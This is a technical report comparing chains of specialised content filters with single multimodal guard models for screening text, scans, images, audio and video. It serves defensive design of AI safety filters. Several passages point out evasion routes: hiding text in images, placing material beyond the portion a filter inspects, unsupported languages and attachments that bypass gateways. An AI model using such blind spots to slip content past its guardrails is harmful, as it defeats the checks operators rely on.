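# Unified multimodal guard models compared with chains of specialised safety filters

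## What are the two designs, and what must a filter decide?

A safety filter is a program that checks whether content breaks a policy, the written rules that define what counts as harmful in a given deployment. Developers first built these filters for short text, such as a user's question or a model's reply. AI systems now also process web pages, scanned documents, photographs, recordings and video in many languages, any of which can contain harmful material.

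In a filter chain, each modality (text, image, audio or video) and each language goes to its own specialised filter, and a rule combines the verdicts. In the other design, one model processes all the content together and gives one verdict. This can be a unified guard model, which is fairly small and trained only for this task, or a frontier-model judge, which is a large general-purpose model that a developer prompts to classify content as harmful or harmless.

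### Why screen the material as well as the question and the answer

Most filtering happens at a model's input and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its guardrails library, lists checks on user input, retrieved documents, dialogue, tool calls and output, and calls the input and output checks the most common. Microsoft's *guardrails overview* lists four checkpoints. The one for tool responses, meaning whatever a search or file reader returns, is still in preview, and nothing scans that content unless a developer sets a control there.

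There is decent evidence that the middle of the pipeline, where documents are added to the question, matters. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 harmful questions, varying the documents supplied with each. With no documents, the models answered between 6% and 26% of the questions correctly. With a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, they answered 41% to 91% correctly. With documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, the range was 4% to 19%, and with random documents it was 3% or less. So a perfect filter, which removed the article containing the answer and left the others on the topic, would have put three of the five models below their no-document rate and the other two within about two points of it.

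A model trained without dangerous knowledge still needs a filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data that excluded text on certain dangerous biology topics. The models lacked the knowledge but answered well when given the relevant abstract. However, the paper notes in a footnote that the model adds little where a search tool can find the harmful text, because a person could use the tool without the model. I think this is a strong objection for well-indexed English text, but a weaker one for a scan that no search engine has read or a recording in a language the user does not speak.

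A document filter also cannot replace the check on the answer. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2% when the model worked with retrieved documents, and that even safe documents could lead to unsafe answers.

Screening a document is also a different task from screening a prompt. A prompt usually contains a request, and the filter judges what the person wants. A document contains no request, may run to thousands of words of which two sentences matter, and may describe a harm in order to report or prevent it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that existing moderation tools suit sentences rather than pages, and may flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm". Most of their own filter's false alarms were pages that merely reported a hateful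 or violent incident. The remedy also differs, because an input check can reject the whole request (NVIDIA, *NeMo Guardrails*), while a retrieval check can reject individual retrieved chunks and let the model carry on with the other sources.

For these reasons, a developer can learn only a limited amount about document screening from chat results. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages attached to each. Verdicts changed in 10.9% of cases on average (3% to 24%, depending on the guard), and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. One passage was enough to cause most of the effect. The guards were judging the questions, not the passages, so the experiment does not directly measure document screening. It does show that a guard that performs well on chat messages alone may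 do worse when other text is added.

### One page, three arrangements

A Portuguese web page might contain body text, a scanned table, a labelled diagram and a three-minute narrated clip. Any harmful content could be in one of these or spread across several.

In a filter chain, software first splits the page into parts. The body text goes to a filter that handles Portuguese, or to a translator and then to an English filter. Microsoft's *content filter severity levels* lists Portuguese among the eight languages on which the company trained and tested its text filters, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. The table is an image, so optical character recognition (OCR) turns it into text for the text filter. The diagram goes to an image filter, and its labels go through OCR. Speech recognition produces a transcript of the clip for the text filter, and the image filter receives still frames.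 Translation, OCR and speech recognition are converters, steps that turn content into text a filter can read. A rule then merges the six verdicts, most simply by blocking the page if any filter flags its part.

None of those filters checks the diagram together with the paragraph that explains it, so the chain cannot detect a joint risk, where two pieces of content are harmless alone but harmful together. A developer can join the extracted texts before filtering them, but the joined text still leaves out the picture itself. Content can also go unchecked because no component is responsible for it. Microsoft's guardrails don't cover content that passes through audio models such as Whisper, so a developer who transcribes the clip with Whisper has to send the transcript to a filter separately.

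A unified guard model takes the page whole, or as much of it as fits. *OmniGuard*, a guard of this kind, has a compact definition:

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

Here x is any mix of text, images, video and audio, and G is the set of policy guidelines. The model returns a label y (safe or unsafe), the violated categories c, and a written explanation e (*OmniGuard*, 2025). The model receives the diagram and its paragraph together, so it may be able to connect them.

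Many multimodal guards could not process all of this page, though. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) compared its own system with two text-only guards, three for text and images, one for video, and one for all formats, the model from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). When a test item paired text with video, the text-and-image guards received only the text. On the Portuguese page, such a guard would miss the clip unless the developer brought the converters back. Many real systems will probably be hybrids that combine a multimodal guard with converters.

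The frontier-model judge receives much the same input, but its makers did not train it specifically for this task. The developer writes the policy into a prompt, attaches the page and asks for a verdict. Mendu and colleagues did this for text with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 491 web pages that two experts had labelled, GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, caught only 23% with the same prompt, because the team had tuned the wording for GPT-4o. The judge may also be the model that will later use the page. In that case, an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, can replace the written verdict.

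The single-model design is recent. Meta's first Llama Guard (2023) read only text, as did most guards that followed it. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) then presented an 11-billion-parameter guard that judges a text prompt together with one image. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* describes it as, to the company's knowledge, the first safety classifier for image understanding by language models. Chi and colleagues do not recommend it for images alone or text alone, so full coverage still required separate models. In 2025 Meta merged its text and vision guards in Llama Guard 4, which its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* offers as a drop-in replacement for both. By February 2026, *OmniGuard* and *GuardReasoner-Omni* had added video and audio.

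### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

In either design, a filter typically scores how likely an item is to be harmful and compares the score with a threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a guard called Jev, uses a single threshold and blocks any item that scores at least 0.50. It also tries a rule with two thresholds, which blocks items scoring 0.90 or above, passes those below 0.30, and for those in between lets the protected model answer and then checks the answer. Some guards print only "safe" or "unsafe", but a developer with access to the guard model can recover a score from the probability it assigns to each word.

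A lower threshold catches more harmful items and flags more harmless ones. Suppose a filter reads 10,000 pages, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 90 of 189, or 48%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), or 0.62. AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ordering. It is not in the table because it describes the scores before anyone sets a threshold.

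A false-positive rate of 1% sounds strict, yet more than half of the alarms in the table are false. Harmless pages outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so a small slice of the harmless pile is as big as nearly all of the harmful pile. In general, if π is the share of items that are harmful,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same two rates to a case where one item in a thousand is harmful. Precision drops to 8.3%, so eleven in twelve alarms are false. Bringing precision back to about 47% requires a false-positive rate of 0.1%. AUC stays the same throughout, so a high AUC gives little indication of how many false alarms a deployment will produce.

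Mendu and colleagues estimated that toxic pages made up 2.1–4.1% of the web collections they studied. At 3%, the filter in the table would reach a precision of 74%, which many operators could accept. But that estimate covers five broad kinds of harm, from hate to illegal activity, so the pages that a filter for one narrow hazard must catch will be far rarer.

Test sets tend to hide the problem because so many of their items are harmful. Chi and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 Vision has a precision of 0.891 on prompts, with a recall of 0.623 and a false-positive rate of 0.052. These figures imply that about 40% of the test items were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 11%. F1 also depends on the share of harmful items because it is calculated from precision and recall, so F1 scores from test sets with different shares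 are not comparable.

Combining detectors can increase false positives. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which concerns detecting AI-generated images rather than harmful ones, an ensemble had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. With 1% of images synthetic, the ensemble's precision was 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a more useful number. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) says that deployments often need to keep the false-positive rate below 1%. It tested an 8-billion-parameter text guard trained to reason in writing before its verdict. At the default threshold, the guard caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With the threshold tightened to a 1% false-positive rate, its recall fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% for a version that answered without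 reasoning. Written reasoning had pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, so no threshold could separate confident errors from correct verdicts. *OmniGuard* and *GuardReasoner-Omni* also use reasoning and may share this weakness, but the experiment covered only text.

Chat tests measure false positives per message, which understates the rate for long documents that are checked in pieces. To run an older toxicity scorer on web pages, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and took the highest score, so every piece was another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless pages that have twenty pieces. Errors on the same page are surely correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

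### Three tests of a design

Good detection figures on separate formats are not enough to choose between a chain and a single model, because harmful content may still get through when it is moved or split between formats. On the Portuguese page, a tester could put the same harmful passage in the body text, then in the scanned table, the diagram's labels and the narration, and check whether recall drops. The tester could then split the passage between the diagram and the text, so that neither half is harmful alone.

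The two designs can also be compared by how much complexity and delay they add. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness in Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety, notes that content filters typically make a system more complex and may add latency. Delay is a bigger problem for retrieved material than for chat, because a filter may have to check several long pages and a video before the model can begin its answer.

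The last is upkeep, the work required when the policy changes, a new language or format arrives, or a supplier replaces a component. That work includes retesting, since a new speech recogniser or a retrained guard can shift the scores and make the old threshold wrong.

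## How does a chain of specialised filters work, and where does it lose content?

A filter chain first detects the content's file type and language. It then splits the content into parts, converts and classifies them, and combines the verdicts, as on the Portuguese page. Any of these steps can lose harmful content, and the final verdict often shows no trace of the loss.

### Which formats have a filter at all

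Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a different filter for almost every format. Comprehend, its text-analysis service, has a filter for text (AWS, *Trust and safety*), and Transcribe, its speech recogniser, has one for recordings (AWS, *Detecting toxic speech*). Rekognition has one for video (AWS, *Detecting inappropriate stored videos*) and another for images. Bedrock Guardrails filters both text and images, within limits set out in AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. Google's Model Armor covers more formats in one service, but it does not support audio, video or any request that combines text with an image (Google Cloud, *Model Armor overview*).

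| Content | Amazon's services | Google's Model Armor |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Comprehend: English only, up to ten strings of 1 KB per request. Bedrock Guardrails: languages depend on the tier | Yes, in multiple languages |
| Documents | The developer extracts text and images first | Text from PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel, CSV and TXT files; not the images inside them |
| Images | Rekognition. Bedrock Guardrails: PNG and JPEG up to 4 MB, 20 per request | JPEG, PNG and BMP up to 4 MB, one per request |
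| Speech | Transcribe: US English, batch jobs only | No |
| Video | Rekognition: stored files, results arrive later | No |

Microsoft's range looked similar in documentation from around 2024. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists one endpoint (an address to which a developer sends content) for analysing text, one for images, and none for audio or video.

So neither Amazon nor Google has a dedicated filter for the narration on the Portuguese page. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* describes the usual workaround, which is to transcribe the soundtrack and send the transcript to a text filter. If that filter is Comprehend, the developer also has to translate the transcript into English.

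### Routing and splitting

The router, the software that decides which filter gets which part, needs a fallback for files it cannot parse. Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes*, which covers scanning files for sensitive data, describes a fallback in which the scanner converts the file to plain text and reads that, with some loss of detection quality. The scanner applies OCR to images inside documents only in some regions and treats them as raw binary data elsewhere. The same scanned table could therefore yield readable text in one region and probably nothing useful in another.

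What gets scanned depends on how the developer connects the filter as well as on the filter itself. Model Armor accepts text, documents and images when a developer calls it directly. According to Google Cloud, however, only one of its integrations with other Google services, Gemini Enterprise, handles documents, and the rest scan only text. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and AI models, can pass text and images to Amazon's filter but doesn't send it file or PDF attachments. A team could test the filter carefully and still not notice that PDFs bypass it.

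Detecting the language correctly does not help if the chosen filter does not support it. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists Portuguese for the Standard tier of the content filters, but only English, French and Spanish for the Classic tier. It warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. Coverage also varies between checks in the same product. In the Standard tier, the check for developer-banned topics supports Hausa and Somali, but the harmful-content filter supports neither. The word filter covers only English, French and Spanish. If the router sends a Hausa page to this guardrail and no check flags it, the developer has little evidence that the page is safe.

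The chain then splits the text, because services limit the size of a request. Microsoft's text endpoint accepts up to 10,000 characters at a time. Comprehend accepts up to 1 KB per string and returns a separate result for each, so the classifier receives a passage that crosses a split as two separate pieces. Overlapping the pieces reduces this problem but requires more checks, which produce more false alarms.

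Some filters check only part of the content they receive. Amazon's image filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image, a small part of a dense scanned page. Model Armor checks the first 256 web addresses, and Microsoft analyses only the first frame of an animated image. Anyone who knows these limits can place harmful material in the part that the filter skips.

Page breaks cause losses too. In *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) present a 0.8-billion-parameter document-reading model from Alibaba and test whether such models detect that a table continues on the next page. On 890 pairs of pages, two older specialised parsers, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and MinerU2.5-Pro, found 28% and 43% of the continuations, while OvisOCR3 found 98%. The developers built the test themselves, but such a wide gap is hard to dismiss. A filter that receives the second half of a table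 without its column headings may be unable to determine what the quantities refer to.

### What each converter discards

The best recent measurements are of OCR. The usual metric is normalised edit distance, the number of characters that need inserting, deleting or replacing to correct the output, divided by the text's length. The models that Xia and colleagues compare have distances from 0.025 to 0.13 on OmniDocBench v1.6, a widely used set of 1,651 pages. That is 2.5 to 13 errors per hundred characters.

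Scores on those pages may overstate how well the models perform. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 systems on PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 newly generated pages, which reduces the risk that the pages were in the systems' training data. Each page came in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and recaptured (for instance by photographing a printout with a phone). The best text score, averaged over the three versions, was 78 out of 100 (an edit distance of 0.22). Digital degradation lowered a combined score for text, formulas and tables by 3.3 points on average, and recapture lowered it by 11.6. Reviewers found 83 of the recaptured images very difficult to read, so some of the loss comes from the photographs and no converter could recover it.

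Answer keys contain errors as well. *WeVisDoc* (2026) cites an audit of the previous version of OmniDocBench that confirmed 2,580 labelling errors among 21,353 scored blocks, or about 12%. Developers' own scores also need checking. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 95.24 for its system on a set of recaptured pages, while Xia and colleagues, citing the official leaderboard, list it at 92.73. Xiaomi reports 87.94 on a harsher set with glare and blur.

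OCR is less accurate outside clean pages in major languages, although this is changing quickly. On *MDPBench* (March 2026), a benchmark in 17 languages, open-source systems scored 17.8% lower on photographed documents and 14.0% lower on non-Latin scripts. Xia and colleagues report that OvisOCR2, released in July, scored 23.7 points lower on non-Latin than on Latin scripts on the same benchmark. For OvisOCR3, in October, the gap was 1.5 points. A developer who rejected OCR for Arabic or Hindi documents in the spring should probably test it again.

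For a safety filter, which words go missing matters more than the average error. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives several examples. One system changed a total on a bill of lading from $426,370 to $420,370. Another read the Greek letters in "δ3-δ50" as digits and produced "53-550". A third dropped the word "Hazelnut" from a photograph of a creased menu, although it had read the word correctly on the clean and digitally degraded versions. A classifier would usually still recognise the subject of a page with a wrong total, but it would do worse if the missing word were the one that made the page harmful. Developers need to know how often a harmful passage comes through OCR accurately enough for a filter to catch it, and none of these benchmarks measures that.

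OvisOCR3 drops some content by design. When it converts a page into a single text document, it replaces every chart or picture with a tag that holds its coordinates, so a text filter receives the paragraph about a diagram followed by a placeholder. The developer can run OCR again on the cropped diagram, but this returns the labels as loose words, without the arrows that connect them to parts of the figure. OvisOCR3 can also return the position of each block of text, but an ordinary text filter has little use for coordinates. The order of the text is also unreliable. The best reading-order score on PureDocBench was 75 out of 100, and the filter may not recognise instructions that are out of order.

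Captioning fills the placeholder with a description but loses detail. Xia and colleagues had models caption 372 figures in up to 100 words each. Qwen3.8-Max, a large general-purpose model also from Alibaba, scored each caption from 0 to 10 against the image, using a reference caption as a checklist. It gave its own captions the highest average, 7.30, and may favour its own style. OvisOCR3 averaged 6.93, and three other specialised parsers averaged between 4.3 and 4.7. A missed figure counts as zero, so a low average can reflect overlooked figures as well as poor descriptions. Captions also tend to cover a picture's main subject and can easily leave out a harmful detail in the background.

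Speech recognition keeps the words but discards tone of voice, gunshots, music and whatever the video shows. Amazon's toxic-speech detector avoids part of this loss by scoring tone and pitch along with the words, and AWS says it can identify toxicity conveyed through either words or tone. It works only in US English, so a Portuguese recording is still reduced to a plain transcript.

The standard measure of transcript accuracy is word error rate, the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words spoken. AWS's *Detecting toxic speech* doesn't report this rate, so a developer would have to measure it, preferably on lectures or interviews like the ones the system will retrieve. Even then, the rate would only indirectly indicate how much harmful content is missed. At an assumed rate of 5%, with errors falling at random, only about 36% of twenty-word sentences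 would be transcribed correctly. Most of the sentences with errors would still make the subject clear, but a misheard slur or chemical name could hide it completely.

Translation, the remaining converter, can distort a passage, and a translation model may refuse to translate harmful text at all.

### Combining the verdicts

The classifiers at the end of the chain rarely report on the same scale. Comprehend's example output scores the sentence "You are so obtuse" 0.92 for insult and 0.72 for overall toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. In AWS's *Use DetectModerationLabels*, the image filter labels a picture of a gun as weapon violence with a confidence of 97.3, evidently on a scale of 100. Model Armor reports confidence as low, medium or high. A rule that blocks anything above 0.8 would stop the insult if the developer used Comprehend's insult score, but not if they used its toxicity score. Converting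 the scores to one scale is easy, but a 0.9 from one filter may still come with far more false alarms than a 0.9 from another, so each threshold needs its own labelled examples.

Some services partly coordinate their text and image filters. Oracle's content moderation returns one overall score. According to *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails*, it also returns a field showing whether the problem is in the text, the images or both. Bedrock Guardrails applies one strength setting per category to both text and images. AWS presented this as a remedy for inconsistent filters, which might block a description of something harmful but allow a picture of it. A shared setting doesn't guarantee equal recall, though, because the text and image filters can still differ in accuracy.

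The rule also has to handle missing verdicts. If a developer sends an image to a Google region that lacks image screening, Model Armor returns a failure code instead of a verdict. A rule that checks only for positive flags would let the image through. Amazon's video check runs in the background, so the rule must either wait for its verdict or run without it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

For harmful content that passes through several steps, the chain's recall is the product of the recall at each step:

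recall = r(routing) × r(OCR) × r(translation) × r(classifier)

Each factor is the share of harmful items that the step handles correctly, out of those that reach it intact. Take a harmful passage in the scanned table on the Portuguese page, and assume 0.98 for routing, 0.92 for OCR, 0.95 for translation and 0.90 for the classifier:

0.98 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.771

The chain catches about 77% of such passages, although no single step loses more than 10%. A perfect classifier would raise the figure only to 86%, because the earlier steps lose the other 14%. If the passages were in the body text, they would skip OCR and the chain would catch 84%. This gives anyone trying to evade the filters a reason to put the text in an image.

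Multiplying separately measured rates assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. In practice, a blurred scan is likely to cause trouble at several steps. When failures cluster on the same items, fewer items are lost in total, so overall recall is higher than the product. With these four values, recall can reach at most 90%, if the classifier would also have missed every item lost at the other steps. If each step fails on different items, the losses add up to 25% and recall is 75%. The 77% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the bottom of the range.

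That range holds only if the 0.90 reflects the classifier's performance on the kind of text it will receive. A classifier measured on clean English will probably perform worse on machine-translated OCR output, and the true recall could then fall below 75%.

False positives grow for a different reason. Suppose four filters each wrongly flag 2% of harmless items, their errors are independent, and the chain flags an item if any one of them fires. The chain passes a harmless item only if all four do:

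1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴ = 0.078

So the chain wrongly flags about 7.8% of harmless items, nearly four times the rate of a single filter. With six verdicts, as on the Portuguese page, it wrongly flags 11.4%. If one item in a hundred is harmful, a chain with a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 7.8% is right about only 9% or so of the items it flags. To reduce the four-filter chain's false-positive rate to 2%, the developer would have to reduce each filter's rate to about 0.5%, and the stricter thresholds would lower recall somewhat.

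Correlated errors lower the combined false-positive rate. It stays at 2% if all four filters wrongly flag the same pages, such as news reports about a massacre, but reaches 8% if their errors never overlap. As with recall, the estimate that assumes independence is close to the worst case.

A developer might instead require two filters to agree before blocking anything. Under the same assumptions, this cuts the false-positive rate to about 0.2%, but it makes sense only when the filters examine the same content. On the Portuguese page, only one filter processes the narration, so this rule would let through anything harmful the narrator says.

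### The case for chains

Specialised components can be very good at their one job. In Xia and colleagues' comparison on PureDocBench, OvisOCR3 scored 82.3 overall, ahead of the large general-purpose models Qwen3.8-Max (80.6), Claude Opus 5 (77.1) and GPT-5.6 Sol (69.2). But across the 58 systems in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, multi-stage specialist parsers lost an average of 14.2 points on recaptured pages, while general-purpose models lost 9.3. These scores measure how well a model reads a page, and a model that reads well may still misjudge the content.

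Because its components can fail separately, the chain also has a second chance to catch harmful content that appears twice. If the same passage is in both the scanned table and the body text, the rates above imply that the chain catches at least one copy 89% of the time if the text classifier treats the two copies alike, and 96% if the misses are independent. Independence is unlikely, since both copies end up at the same classifier. A second OCR engine also adds less protection than it would if the engines failed independently, because nearly all of the 58 systems did worse on the recaptured pages. An image filter and a text filter share less, so their failures are probably closer to independent.

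The strongest practical advantage of a chain may be the intermediate text it produces. A reviewer can compare the OCR output or transcript with the original to see whether the converter lost the passage or the classifier misjudged it, and an engineer can then repair that component alone. Model Armor helps in the same way by reporting which filters fired and which did not. When a single model gives a wrong verdict, it is much harder to tell whether it misread the page or misapplied the policy.

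Finally, a chain can include tools that match content against a list. Microsoft's service combines its classifiers with lists of banned terms, and customers can add their own. A hash list does the same for files. Software computes a short fingerprint of an image and looks it up among the fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified as illegal. Some fingerprints tolerate resizing or compression, but none can detect an illegal image that isn't already on the list. A classifier can judge whether a new image looks harmful, but it cannot establish that an image is a known illegal file. Microsoft says customers cannot use its content-safety service to detect illegal child exploitation images. A developer who moves to a unified guard model would therefore still need a hash list beside it, but the list takes little compute and doesn't require keeping the rest of the chain.

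## How does a single multimodal guard model work, and does it match the specialists?

A unified guard model processes text, images and sound in one network and returns one verdict, so it needs no converters and no rule for merging verdicts. In published tests, the best of these models roughly match text-only guards on text and beat image-only guards on most image test sets. The one that covers video does worse than a dedicated video guard on two of three test sets. For audio, the papers don't include a comparison with a speech recogniser followed by a text guard, which would matter most.

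### One sequence for every format

A single multimodal guard model first turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) of equal length. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each. An image encoder cuts a picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. An audio encoder does the same for short slices of sound, and the model takes in video as a series of frames. The model then places all the vectors in one sequence and passes it through a transformer, a network that can update each vector using information from the others.

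On the Portuguese page, the vector for an arrow in the diagram can therefore include information from the sentence that explains the arrow. Whether this affects the verdict depends on training.

General-purpose models use the same arrangement, so developers usually start from one that already handles the formats and train it further on labelled examples. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard built this way on Google's Gemma 3. Its image encoder receives every picture resized to 896 by 896 pixels, which may make small print on a dense scan illegible. The guard produces no OCR output that would let a reviewer notice the loss.

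### Llama Guard 4, a pruned general model

Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a general mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has one shared expert, a sub-network that processes every token, and sixteen routed experts, from which a router chooses for each token. Meta deleted the router and the routed experts and kept the shared one, according to its account of the model in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. This left a dense model of 12 billion parameters, in which every token passes through the same weights. It keeps Scout's tokeniser and vision encoder, and Meta says it runs on a single GPU.

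After the pruning, Meta trained the model only on safety data. It reused the examples behind the two guards that Llama Guard 4 replaced, and added new multilingual text and prompts containing several images, mostly two to five. The mix was roughly three parts text-only to one part with images. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, the codes of the violated categories from a list of fourteen. Meta cautions that judging some categories, such as defamation and false election information, may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems where those hazards matter a lot.

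### Shieldstral, which scores a yes/no question

Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard model from the French company Mistral, checks content against a question written by the developer rather than a fixed list of harm categories. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt with three fields. The instruction sets the context and how strict to be. The query is a single yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The document field holds the content, which can be text, an image or both.

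The model doesn't write a sentence in reply. Like any language model, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for how likely that token is to come next. Shieldstral uses only the logits for "yes" and "no", and a softmax turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the diagram and its paragraph produce a logit of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and

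s = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82

At the default threshold of 0.5, the guard flags any page for which "yes" has the higher logit, including this one. The score depends only on the gap between the logits, so 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. At a threshold of 0.9, the gap would have to be about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), so the guard would not flag this page.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) calls the score calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of items scoring 0.8 are harmful. That can be true only when harmful items make up a particular share of the content being scored, so a developer whose pages are rarely harmful should expect a lower percentage.

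The team trained Shieldstral by fine-tuning its language model with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights. They don't describe any safety training of the image encoder. If they left the encoder unchanged, safety training changed how the transformer uses the image vectors but not what those vectors contain, so the model can't use any detail that the encoder drops.

### Adding sound, video and written reasoning

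Neither Llama Guard 4 nor Shieldstral accepts audio or video. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni do, because both start from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model from Alibaba that already has encoders for text, images, audio and video. Both come in 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. The two teams mainly had to collect safety examples in every format, and both attached written reasoning to the labels.

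*OmniGuard* collected about 210,000 labelled samples and used larger models to write a critique of each: gpt-oss-120b for text, Qwen3-VL-235B for pictures and video, and Kimi-Audio for sound. These models received the correct label along with the content, so they only had to justify it. The guard model then learned to produce both the labels and the critiques. A guard trained this way may give a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict. A reviewer can use the critique to find the passage in question, but should be more cautious about treating it as the reason the guard flagged the page.

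GuardReasoner-Omni writes its reasoning before its verdict. It was trained on 181,000 samples in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate reasoning written by larger models. The second used reinforcement learning on hard cases only, which were the items the model got right on some of eight tries and wrong on others. The model received a reward of 0.5 for correctly labelling the user's prompt and another 0.5 for correctly labelling the reply.

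Long reasoning reduced the model's reward, but only when both labels were correct. The penalty started at 250 tokens and could not exceed 0.4, so a long answer with both labels right still earned at least 0.6, more than the 0.5 for getting one label right. Training therefore never rewarded brevity over accuracy. Compared with the same training without the penalty, average length fell from 280 tokens to 177, and F1 on prompts rose slightly, from 86.05% to 86.39% for the larger version.

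Reasoning produces small but consistent gains in *OmniGuard*, though it slows the model's answers. Compared with a version trained on the same task with labels alone, adding critiques raised F1 by 1.5 points on text, 1.2 on images, 1.6 on video and 2.1 on audio. F1 at a default threshold cannot reveal the problem that Chegini and colleagues found in a text guard, where reasoning sharply reduced recall once they held false positives to 1%.

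The 7-billion-parameter versions have these average F1 scores, with GuardReasoner-Omni's covering harmful prompts only:

| Format | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Images | 74.9% | 92.4% |
| Video | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| Audio | 65.8% | 86.0% |

The table's scores for the two guards are not directly comparable, because the papers use different test sets and *GuardReasoner-Omni* weights each set by its size. Its image average depends heavily on SPA-VL, a set of 7,000 text-and-image pairs on which the guard scores 99.6%. Some of the guard's training data also came from SPA-VL. On the three image sets that both papers use, the unweighted averages are 76.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni and 74.9% for OmniGuard, which reduces the lead from 17 points to about one.

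Larger guard models do not always perform better. The 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-Omni scores higher than the 7-billion version on text prompts (83.8% versus 82.0%), and the smaller OmniGuard does slightly better than the larger one on images.

### Text: close to the best specialists

Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral, the smallest model in their comparison, has an average F1 of 84.9% on text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a text-only guard with 20 billion parameters, has the same average even at its highest reasoning setting. Despite the equal averages, Shieldstral is clearly weaker in some languages, including Arabic and Indonesian.

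GuardReasoner-Omni comes close too. Its smaller version scores 83.8% on harmful prompts, against 84.3% for the best text-only model in the paper, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from Alibaba. The specialists lead by more on harmful replies, where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 78.8% and the better of the two GuardReasoner-Omni versions scores 75.3%. Neither task is document screening, but judging replies is arguably closer to it, since a reply, like a document, provides information rather than asking for it.

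NVIDIA's own figures for Nemotron 3.5, again as F1, show a similar difference between prompts and replies on one of the three English sets:

| Test set | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| XSTest | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| VLGuard (images) | 0.90 | not tested |

### Images: ahead, except on a specialist's own benchmark

Shieldstral averages 83.8% F1 on what its paper calls multimodal benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for OmniGuard, the next best. The baselines include ShieldGemma 2, a guard that Google built for images alone. LlavaGuard, a 7-billion-parameter specialist in checking images, scores highest on the third of the three test sets, with 81.4% on the benchmark its own developers created. *OmniGuard* reports the same pattern, with LlavaGuard leading on that benchmark at 79.6%, against 73.5% for the larger OmniGuard, and trailing by about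 nine points on each of the other two sets.

A likely explanation for LlavaGuard's lead is that it was trained on the same categories as the test, so it has learned which images the test counts as unsafe, which a more general guard can only approximate. If so, the lead is a reason to match the guard to the deployment's policy, but only a weak reason to prefer an image-only model.

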